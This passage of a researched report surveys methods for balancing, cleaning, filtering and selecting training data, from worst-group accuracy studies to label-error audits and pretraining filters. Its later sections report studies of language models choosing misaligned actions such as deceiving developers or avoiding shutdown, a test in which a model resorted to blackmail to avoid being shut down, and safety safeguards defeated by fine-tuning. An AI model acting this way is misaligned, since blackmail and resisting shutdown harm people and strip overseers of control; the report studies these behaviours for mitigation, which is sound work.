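The errors suggested shortcut learning. Suppose a disease is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B. A model that treats being from hospital A as a sign of disease will do better on A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and worse on A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. For most diseases, the damage was greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one.

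They then balanced the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. In 45 of the 47 cases where plain merging had hurt, balancing gave better results than plain merging, but in only 33 of those 45 did it also do better than the original hospital's data alone. In the 61 cases where plain merging had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded useful images.

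The absolute figures should be read with some caution because the median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%, so most of these models failed almost completely on at least one group. When a disease is rare, a model that nearly always predicts "healthy" misses most sick patients, and a lower threshold for predicting disease might have changed some of the comparisons.

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, used patient records, which are closer to a registry's files, to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. They used 1,500 training cases from each hospital and tried three kinds of model, including boosted trees. With the simplest model, adding one hospital's data raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01.

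It would help to know in advance which sources to add. Shen and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, assuming that hospitals are similar if their records are hard to distinguish. The score from this classifier weakly predicted how well a model trained at one hospital would work at the other (the correlation was about 0.3 in absolute value). Differences in the patients' age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how well the model would transfer.

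At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855 but lowered accuracy for the worst-served group from 75% to 50%. Adding data from the three least similar hospitals instead lowered the AUC from 0.842 to 0.826. At another hospital, adding data from the three most similar raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 58% to 83%. The researchers suspect that small samples explain these swings in accuracy, since each test set contained only 400 patients. The registry would need a much larger test set to trust any finding about a small group.

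### Discarding data to break a known shortcut

If an organization knows which shortcut a model uses, it can rebuild the dataset so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared this with more elaborate methods on four standard tasks.

In one task, a network classifies whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The training set contains 22,880 photographs of blond women but only 1,387 of blond men, alongside 71,629 of women and 66,874 of men with other hair colours, so a model can use a male face as evidence against blond hair. Idrissi and colleagues cut each of the four groups to 1,387 photographs. This kept 5,548 of the 162,770 photographs, or 3.4%, yet the lowest accuracy among the four groups rose from 79.7% to 85.6%.

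The other tasks were to classify birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, to detect toxic online comments, and to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The table gives averages over all four tasks.

| Training method | Needs groups in training data | Worst-group accuracy | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 39 |
| Discard until classes are equal | No | 69.6% | 19 |
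| Resample so classes are equal | No | 76.2% | 39 |
| Resample so groups are equal | Yes | 78.4% | 33 |
| Discard until groups are equal | Yes | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 39 |

The classes are the answers, such as "blond" and "not blond", and the groups divide each class further by the person's sex or the bird's background. Resampling makes examples from small groups appear more often during training, which has a similar effect to giving them extra weight. Group DRO is a specialised method that keeps shifting weight towards whichever group currently has the highest error.

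Group DRO's lead comes from the sentence-pair task, where it reached 78% and balancing reached about 69%. On the other three tasks, discarding examples until the groups were equal averaged 82.2%, and Group DRO averaged 81.3%. The shortcut in the sentence-pair task is words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence, which help with only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues think that discarding most of the examples hurt more there than breaking such a weak shortcut helped.

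Discarding and resampling perform almost equally well in the table, but resampling depends more on safeguards against memorisation, such as stopping training early. When the researchers chose only among models trained without these safeguards, resampling by group lost 12 points and discarding lost 1.5. A large network can eventually fit every training example almost perfectly. The penalties for errors are then close to zero, so multiplying them by different weights changes little. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for handling shifts in the source of data, cites earlier work on very large networks in which discarding majority examples helped the minority but giving the minority extra weight failed.

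Group records are harder to avoid than the table suggests. Every method in the table relied on a validation set, a separate sample for choosing among trained models, in which each example's group was known. When Idrissi and colleagues ignored those groups and chose models by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A registry could perhaps avoid labeling its whole archive by group, but it would need group labels for a sample.

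Standard tasks such as classifying images of pasted birds are convenient for research but may be easier than real problems. The researchers suggest this because models did so well on a small fraction of the data. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that the field remains mostly academic, with little industry involvement and most methods still some way from routine use.

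### Cues that nobody labelled

Balancing a dataset removes only the correlations that somebody has recorded. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied networks that name the objects or activities in photographs of people. They tested how well a second program, the "attacker", could guess from those names alone whether a photograph showed a man or a woman.

In the activity dataset, an attacker given the true activities guessed the person's gender correctly 68% of the time, because some activities appeared more often with women and others with men. The researchers then discarded photographs until each activity appeared equally often with women and men. This removed about 40% of the data and lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54%, close to chance. But an attacker given the output of a model trained on the balanced photographs was still right 75% of the time,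 compared with 77% before balancing.

Because the model makes mistakes, comparing its output directly with the true labels would be misleading. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's output. They define bias amplification as how much better the attacker did with the model's output than with these altered labels. Bias amplification was 20.5 percentage points before balancing and 21.6 afterwards. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

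In the object dataset, balancing removed 73% of the photographs. Amplification went from 9.9 to 10.4 points, and F1 fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

Wang and colleagues propose that models can learn gender bias from things in photographs that nobody labelled. Children may appear in many pictures of cooking, and across all the pictures they appear more often with women. A model that uses children as a sign of cooking will then predict cooking too often for women, even if the dataset contains equal numbers of men and women who cook.

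Some of the measured amplification may reflect a difference in detail, because the attacker received the model's detailed scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels. The measure also detects information about gender in the output, which does not necessarily mean the model makes more errors for women. Still, the experiment is good evidence that equal counts do not remove information about a group from a model.

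Changing the training procedure worked better than changing the data. The researchers penalised the network whenever another network could infer gender from its internal representations. On the object dataset, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and lowered F1 by only 1.2. An organization that buys its model and controls only the training examples may not have this option.

### Choosing which examples to remove

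Balancing discards majority examples at random, although some may do far more harm than others. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024) looks for the harmful ones in four steps.

1. Estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer for each validation example. Retraining without every example in turn would take too long, so a method called TRAK estimates the effects from the direction in which each example pushes the model's parameters. It averages over many models, typically 100, that each train on half of the data.
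2. Average these effects within each group of the validation set.
3. Combine the group averages into one score, giving more weight to groups on which the original model has a higher loss (the average penalty for wrong or unsure answers):

 score of example i = sum over groups of [exp(loss of group) × effect of i on group] / sum over groups of exp(loss of group)

4. Remove every example with a negative score and train the model again.

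For example, suppose the model has a loss of 0.2 on group A and 1.2 on group B, which gives weights of 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. A training example that helps A by 0.02 and harms B by 0.01 scores 0.27 × 0.02 − 0.73 × 0.01 = −0.0019, so the method removes it, even though it helps A more than it harms B. If it helped A by 0.03, its score would be slightly positive and the method would keep it.

Jain and colleagues tested the method on three of the tasks that Idrissi and colleagues used and on a fourth, in which a network judges whether a celebrity is young or old. In the photographs for the fourth task, young women and old men greatly outnumber old women and young men. Balancing would remove 30,000 of the 50,000 photographs, while the new method needed to remove only about 10,000.

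| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Discard until groups are equal | Resample so groups are equal | Remove harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Blond or not | 45.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Birds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 76.0% |

Selective removal did better than discarding at random in all four tasks, but it only tied with resampling on age. Its largest gain over balancing came on the sentence pairs, where random discarding had also worked poorly for Idrissi and colleagues. The two teams' figures are not directly comparable. Ordinary training reached 79.7% on hair colour in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, probably because they used group records to choose the best version of every model, including the ordinary one.

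The method needs group labels only for the validation set. A variant avoids even those by looking for validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training data, and it reached between 75% and 83.8% on the four tasks. The burden is mostly computational, since someone has to train all those extra models before the final one.

In the subgroups with the worst scores, the researchers found many labelling errors, such as confusion between platinum blond and grey hair. But the method works only if the validation labels are right. In the registry's restaurant files, many frauds are labelled "no fraud". A correctly labelled restaurant fraud in the training data would lower the model's confidence in those false labels, so the method could mark the correct example as harmful and remove it.

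### Which findings held on newer models

Larrazabal, Zech, Wang, Idrissi and their colleagues experimented on networks that are now several generations old. More recent tests support balancing, but suggest that how an organization does it can matter a great deal.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports results for Swin-Tiny, a newer type of image network, on the bird and hair-colour tasks. Whether examples were discarded, repeated or given extra weight greatly affected worst-group accuracy, so the near tie between discarding and resampling in the earlier averages is a poor guide to any particular model. Average accuracy stayed almost the same across the methods for balancing classes, so an organization that monitored only the average could miss the difference.

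Weighting examples individually brings modest further gains. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that weights each example based on its estimated effect on the groups. With the same number of group labels, its worst-group accuracy was on average 1 point higher than that of a simpler method that retrains only a network's last step on balanced data. The new method set records on the sentence pairs and the toxic comments and came close to the best results on the other two tasks. This fits the earlier finding that simple balancing is weakest on the sentence pairs.

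Improving a model's accuracy on the worst-served group can reduce its accuracy on others. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), a program estimates which bird pictures belong to neglected groups by measuring how sensitive a trained model is to small changes in each picture. Retraining with more emphasis on those pictures raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% but lowered accuracy for the majority groups by 1 to 2 points. The program flagged about twice as many pictures as it should have, but this did little harm. These results are preliminary because they come from one training run on one dataset.

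### Synthetic examples

An organization can generate artificial examples for small groups instead of discarding examples from large ones. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) shows that, in theory, adding synthetic examples is equivalent to reweighting the real ones if data is unlimited and the generator is perfect. Any practical advantage over reweighting must therefore come from filling gaps in a limited dataset or from what the generator learned elsewhere. The generator's errors reduce that advantage. In the paper's experiments, suitable generators could outperform reweighting, but the gains depended on the problem and the generator.

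*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) provides the most direct comparison with balancing. The researchers trained disease classifiers on up to 58,499 real image slices, with or without 40,000 synthetic slices balanced across demographic groups. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training data | Average score | Worst subgroup |
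|---|---|---|
| All real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Balanced subset of real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| All real slices plus 40,000 synthetic | 0.852 | 0.33 |

Balancing the real data helped the worst-served subgroup a little but lowered average performance. Adding synthetic data improved both, although the worst-served subgroup remained far behind. When real data were scarcest, at only 500 slices, adding the same 40,000 synthetic slices made the classifier worse because the peculiarities of the artificial images overwhelmed the small real sample.

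*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training a chest X-ray model on synthetic images before real ones improved its performance in every demographic subgroup examined. For subgroups defined by sex and age, this model had the smallest performance gap between the best and worst subgroups on three of four test datasets. Synthetic data also narrowed the gap in underdiagnosis, where a model calls sick patients healthy, which was smallest for models trained on synthetic images alone.

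Other gains have been smaller. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tests ways of editing real X-rays to show how the same patient might look with or without a disease. Using the edited images to make the disease equally common in both sexes slightly narrowed the performance gap between men and women with every method. The researchers did not control for age, and the benefit to fairness between age groups varied by method. The method that helped least on age also altered parts of the image unrelated to the disease.

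All three sets of experiments used medical images, and a generator of fictitious company files might behave quite differently. Such a generator would also reproduce any label bias in its training data. If the registry trained one on its restaurant files, the artificial restaurants would have the same misleadingly low fraud rate as the recorded ones.

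## Experiments on finding and correcting wrong records

Balancing a dataset does not change its labels. If clerks at the registry recorded some outcomes wrongly, caseworkers could correct them by rereading all the files, but that might take as much work as investigating new ones. It takes less work to have a model flag the labels that fit badly with the rest of the data and ask people to reread only those files.

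### Confident learning, step by step

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method of this kind.

1. Get held-out predictions. The registry splits its files into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and has it score the fourth, then rotates until every file has a score. No model scores a file it trained on, because it might have memorised the wrong label.
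2. Set a threshold for each class. This is the average probability of the class among the files that carry its label.
3. Make a table of given labels against likely labels. A file's likely label is the class whose threshold it reaches, or the more probable class if it reaches both. A file that reaches neither stays out of the table.
4. Rank the files whose two labels differ. The most suspect has the lowest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus that of the strongest alternative.

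Here are ten invented files.

| File | Given label | Probability of fraud | Probability of no fraud | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fraud | 0.65 | 0.35 | Fraud |
| B | Fraud | 0.52 | 0.48 | Fraud |
| C | Fraud | 0.45 | 0.55 | Fraud |
| D | Fraud | 0.08 | 0.92 | No fraud |
| E | No fraud | 0.02 | 0.98 | No fraud |
| F | No fraud | 0.05 | 0.95 | No fraud |
| G | No fraud | 0.08 | 0.92 | No fraud |
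| H | No fraud | 0.10 | 0.90 | No fraud |
| I | No fraud | 0.30 | 0.70 | Neither |
| J | No fraud | 0.45 | 0.55 | Fraud |

The threshold for fraud is (0.65 + 0.52 + 0.45 + 0.08) / 4 = 0.425, and the threshold for no fraud is 0.833. The caseworker rereads D first (margin 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84) and then J (0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10). Comparing each label with the more probable outcome would flag C and miss J. The separate thresholds help because models seldom give a rare class a high probability.

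The table also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. One of the four files labelled "fraud" looks mislabelled, as does one of the five "no fraud" files that reached a threshold. Applying that one-in-five rate to all six "no fraud" files gives 1.2 wrong labels, so the estimated total is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 in ten.

Northcutt and his co-authors prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. Roughly, errors in the probabilities must always be too small to move a file across a threshold, and the chance of a wrong label must depend only on the true class. The registry's files don't meet the second condition, because its investigators missed far more frauds among restaurants than among builders.

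To test confident learning, the researchers deliberately changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The method found 86 to 88% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. Removing the flagged photographs before training raised accuracy from about 78% to 91%. On real product reviews, with a simple word-based model, the method tended to flag correctly labeled sarcastic reviews.

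### Wrong answers in well-known tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Five online workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for quick sketches.

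The 3.3% is a lower bound because the workers never saw the unflagged examples. Experts later reviewed a sample from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found label problems in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. That would put ImageNet's overall rate near 20%, compared with the 6% that the workers had confirmed. But in more than half of the faulty unflagged images, the given label was one of two that fit the image, which is a milder fault than a label that doesn't fit.

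Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. Part of the reversal may come from how they chose the images, since they included an image only if people accepted an alternative label proposed by ResNet-50, a model closely related to ResNet-18. Still, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%, so an organization with a higher share of mislabelled records than ImageNet could easily deploy the wrong model.

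More recent audits have found higher error rates. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a complete relabelling of the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs, in which 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the photographs that all 66 of its classifiers got wrong, 61% of the original labels were wrong. An older relabelling puts the overall rate at 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of the images, so the estimated error rate varies even when people relabel carefully.

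Some of the highest error rates come from tests in which a model turns a question into a database query. An automated audit, *SALUS* (2026), estimates that about 37% of the tasks in BIRD, a popular test of this kind, still contained errors after a clean-up in November 2025. The audit costs about 3 cents per task. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), researchers corrected part of BIRD and reran 16 systems. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, with one system rising from 62% to 81%, and the ranking changed substantially.

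Error rates also vary widely between tests of the same kind. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic language model, describes a review of every test item that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. The developers removed 5.3% of 69,168 items overall, but 0.6% from one test and 18.2% from another. An organization therefore has to measure the error rate in its own data instead of relying on a figure from another dataset.

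### When cleaning the training data helps

Finding wrong labels doesn't guarantee a better model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a dataset more like a registry's, with records of 870,514 apps, each labeled by whether it disappeared from Google's app store. Three detection methods agreed on 7,598 suspect labels. Removing those apps or flipping their labels did not improve the model, whose AUC stayed at about 0.79.

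The suspect apps made up less than 1% of the data, so correcting them could hardly change an overall average, and removing them also removed useful information. The test labels contained errors too, which may have hidden some of the benefit. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a fifth of the training labels were wrong and the test labels were not altered. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that removing suspect examples can help even when detection is imperfect, because a wrong label often does more harm than a lost example. That seems right for data with many wrong labels, but the app experiment suggests it doesn't hold everywhere.

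### What automated cleaning does to groups

Many organizations retrain too often for people to review every correction, so they let software make the changes. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects fairness by training 26,400 models on five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease. Software filled in missing values, replaced extreme values, or flipped the labels that confident learning flagged. All three kinds of repair worsened fairness more often than they improved it, although the most common result was no significant change.

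In an extended version from 2024, Guha and colleagues also report fixing a bug in the shared testing software that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. The 2024 figures differ from the earlier ones and are safer to use. The table gives the share of comparisons in which cleaning made a significant difference, with groups defined by sex, race or age.

| Repair | Accuracy: better / worse | Gap in precision: smaller / larger | Gap in miss rates: smaller / larger |
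|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 43.5% / 13.0% | 30.6% / 22.2% | 14.8% / 37.0% |
| Extreme values | 22.2% / 47.6% | 14.8% / 23.8% | 3.7% / 48.7% |
| Labels | 61.9% / 23.8% | 33.3% / 47.6% | 81.0% / 4.8% |

A "miss" here means denying someone a good outcome they deserved, such as refusing a loan to a person who would have repaid it. Automatically replacing extreme values looks like a bad idea by every measure. Repairing labels usually narrowed the gap in misses but tended to widen the gap in precision. This finding about labels rests on only 21 comparisons, and nobody knew the true labels in any of the datasets.

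In 37 of 40 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure, at least one cleaning method did not worsen fairness. An organization can therefore try several methods and count the errors for each group before and after cleaning. However, only 17 combinations had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy.

Cleaning can harm a small group by treating its unusual but correct records as errors. Suppose the registry has files on 980 ordinary companies, whose starting capital averages €50,000 with a standard deviation of €10,000, and on 20 cooperatives that each have €100,000. Across all 1,000 files, the mean is €51,000 and the standard deviation about €12,100. A common rule treats anything more than three standard deviations from the mean as an error, which here includes anything above about €87,400. The rule flags all 20 cooperatives and hardly any ordinary companies. If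 the software then replaces the flagged values with the mean, it erases a real difference between cooperatives and ordinary companies.

The same thing can happen to labels. With only 20 cooperatives in the training data, a model classifies them mostly by patterns among ordinary companies, so an honest cooperative may look fraudulent and its correct "no fraud" label may look wrong. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that standard methods are poor at correcting labels in rare classes and can add new errors.

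This mechanism is plausible, but Guha and colleagues did not show that it caused their results. In most of their comparisons, the suspect labels belonged more often to the privileged group. They suggest that detection methods may catch only the kinds of error that affect the majority, which would leave a small group's real errors in place. Those errors may matter a good deal, since the experiments with deliberately flipped labels in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) suggest that even a low rate of wrong labels may make it harder for a model to learn a minority group's patterns.

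### Spending a relabelling budget

Suppose the registry has 10,000 files and can pay caseworkers to reread 1,000 of them at €20 each. Assume the error rates from the expert review of ImageNet. Confident learning flags 11% of the files, and 41.4% of the labels in those files are wrong, compared with 16.0% in the rest. The overall error rate is 0.11 × 41.4% + 0.89 × 16.0% = 18.8%.

| How the registry picks 1,000 files | Wrong labels found | Cost per wrong label |
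|---|---|---|
| At random | 188 | €106 |
| From the flagged files | 414 | €48 |

Using the flags more than doubles the yield, and a better ranking can do more. In Guo's audit, 58% of the labels were wrong among the 3.8% of images whose labels his classifiers scored lowest, about five times the overall rate. But he averaged 66 classifiers, and most organizations have far fewer. Flagging also misses most of the wrong labels, 1,424 of 1,879 in the example.

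The ranking fails on systematic errors that the model has learned, such as the missed restaurant frauds. It also wastes effort on files that are correct but unusual, and on ambiguous ones about which experts disagree. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not closely match those that people recognised. In the 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues, people confirmed only 54 of the 275 flagged CIFAR-10 test labels as errors, so automatically changing all 275 would have made 221 correct labels wrong.

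The registry can protect itself by using part of its budget to reread a random sample of unflagged files. If it rereads 800 flagged files and 200 random unflagged ones, it finds about 363 wrong labels (331 flagged and 32 unflagged) instead of 414, but it also learns the error rate among the unflagged files to within about 5 percentage points. It can also draw some of the random files from each small group, where the ranking is least reliable.

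### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

Confident learning is a method for finding labels that are probably wrong. Jain and colleagues used data attribution to find harmful examples. This method estimates how a prediction would change if a particular example were missing from the training data.

Influence functions do this without retraining the model for each example. At the best-fitting parameters, the slopes of all the examples' penalties cancel out. Removing example i upsets this balance by its own slope, gᵢ, and the parameters have to shift to restore it:

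change in parameters ≈ H⁻¹ gᵢ

change in the penalty on case t ≈ gₜ · H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gₜ is the slope of the penalty on case t, and H is a matrix that measures how sharply the total penalty curves around the fitted parameters. If the second result is positive, removing the example would worsen the prediction for case t.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, θ, which is the fraud risk it predicts for every firm, and the penalty (θ − y)². With 20 frauds in 100 files, the best θ is 0.2. For one of the frauds, g = 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6, and H = 2 × 100 = 200. The formula predicts that removing the file lowers θ by 0.008, to 0.192. Recalculating θ without the file gives 19 / 99 ≈ 0.1919.

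The formula is harder to apply to a large network. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with a million parameters needs a matrix of a trillion numbers, and practical methods have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which often isn't true of large networks. The effect of one file may also be smaller than the variation between training runs that D'Amour and colleagues found, which is a good reason to average over many models, as Jain and colleagues did.

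Data Shapley addresses another weakness of removing one example at a time. Suppose two nearly identical files reveal the same kind of fraud, and a model is 70% accurate with either or both of them but only 50% accurate with neither. Removing either file alone doesn't change the accuracy, so each appears worthless. Data Shapley adds the files in every possible order and averages how much each one raises accuracy when it is added. Whichever file comes first adds 20 points and the other adds none, so each is worth 10 points on average. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024) mentions proposals to use such values to find records that harm fairness. The exact calculation requires a model for every subset of the data, which means more than a million models for 20 files. Sampling 1,000 random orders of 10,000 files would still take up to 10 million training runs.

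Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, tested a more scalable method called LESS, which estimates each training example's influence on chosen target tasks. They used it to pick 10,000 of 665,000 examples for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model averaged 33.6 on eight tests, compared with 31.9 when trained on 10,000 random examples and 33.7 when trained on 100,000 random ones. LESS did about as well as random selection while using a tenth as many examples, but choosing them took ten times as many GPU hours as the final training. This is good evidence that the selection as a whole was useful, but it doesn't establish that the estimate for any single example was accurate.

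### AI agents as curators

Kang and colleagues' experiment, published in June, mainly tested whether general-purpose coding agents can do this work themselves. An agent inspected the 665,000 examples, wrote a program to select up to 10,000, and received the scores of a model fine-tuned on its selection. It then revised the program, for ten rounds in all. The agent could not alter the training procedure or the tests, and an automatic check rejected selections that contained test questions.

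| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 28.8 |
| 10,000 at random, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
| 10,000 at random, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| 10,000 chosen by LESS | 33.6 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code | 33.7 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code, adapting published methods | 34.0 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

Each agent's score is the average of its best rounds from several sessions, so the fair comparison is with the best of the ten random runs, which Claude Code beat by 1.2 points. The other three agents scored between 32.8 and 33.3. All four ran reliably but mostly made small adjustments, such as changing how many examples came from each source. Only 27% of Claude Code's rounds tried a new kind of strategy. When the researchers required it to adapt a published method in every round, that share rose to 67%, and its sessions scored between 32.6 and 34.9. Newer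 agents may well do better.

Kang and colleagues warn that agents whose selections nobody reviews may amplify biases, remove examples of underrepresented groups, or optimise for a narrow set of tests. They recommend treating each selection as a candidate that people or separate software must check. The program behind the score of 34.9 selected examples on which the model had a high loss but discarded those with the very highest loss as probable noise. It could easily have discarded correct examples from a small group this way.

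## Experiments on filtering and choosing data for language models

The registry might also want a language model to draft replies to letters from companies, but it could not afford to train one from scratch. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) took about 20,000 hours on high-end H100 chips, and those models are far weaker than current commercial ones. The supplier therefore chooses the pretraining data and may disclose little about it. The registry usually controls only the fine-tuning examples, perhaps a few thousand old letters with good replies, and the documents the model draws on when it answers.

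### Removing a subject from pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a supplier can prevent a model from learning one subject, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only the filter applied to the training data. They used harmless questions on related topics to measure how much the models had learned about the subject.

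The full filter has two stages.

1. Software searches every document for technical terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. A document without at least two of these terms stays in the dataset.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as dangerous.

More than 91% of the documents never reached the classifier, so it used only 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the model.

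The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage of training. When the researchers also used the classifier in the final stage, they removed only 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the documents caught by the word list as harmless.

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions, so the researchers had to fix the test first. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss in performance on unrelated subjects.

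Even after the researchers trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps, the models had much less knowledge of it than an unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. One leading safeguard of this kind failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A registry that fine-tunes a model on its own letters could accidentally disable such a safeguard, but it could hardly restore filtered knowledge that way.

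Supplying a filtered model with documents could restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and, with each one, gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models then did well. Filtering limits the knowledge a model gains in training but has little effect on how well it can use a text it is given. If the registry keeps directors' home addresses out of the fine-tuning data but connects the model to a database that contains them, the model can still put them in a letter.

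Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anything in the data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

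### Adding good examples

Tice and colleagues used models of the same size to study the tendency to take misaligned actions, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The internet has many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them that AI assistants behave this way. The researchers used 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one.

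Researchers trained one language model on unfiltered data and another on data filtered with a word list, which removed most discussion of AI, or about 9% of the pretraining documents. They trained two more models on all the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

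| Pretraining data | Scenarios matched by synthetic documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The improvement in the last column suggests that the model had not simply memorised answers to the scenarios. The researchers note that their good examples often describe an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered data contains almost no descriptions of AI systems facing such a choice.

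The comparison is not entirely even, because the researchers wrote the good examples for this kind of test, while the filter could only remove text already on the internet. The test is simple, with two options per scenario, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat.

All four models then received the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Unexpectedly, the model with added bad examples also did somewhat better than the unfiltered one. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

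A supplier could use this method without restarting base training. When the researchers added good examples only in a short extra stage at the end of base training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after further training, compared with 13.2% when they added the examples throughout.

In a test scenario, Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and the company now mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

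### Whose text a filter removes

Filters also remove text unintentionally, and they remove a larger share of some groups' text than others'. In the best-known study, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and co-authors (2021) examined a popular web dataset whose makers had discarded every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in white-aligned English.

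A classifier can have the same fault if it learns from biased labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that people tended to rate tweets in African American English as more toxic. Classifiers trained on these ratings were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive. Raters labeled fewer of these tweets offensive when they were told which dialect a tweet was in.

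Cultural bias persists in newer filters. O'Brien and colleagues list it among the known difficulties of filtering and cite 2025 work by Stranisci and Hardmeier, which found that filters meant to remove harmful text also make vulnerable groups rarer in the data.

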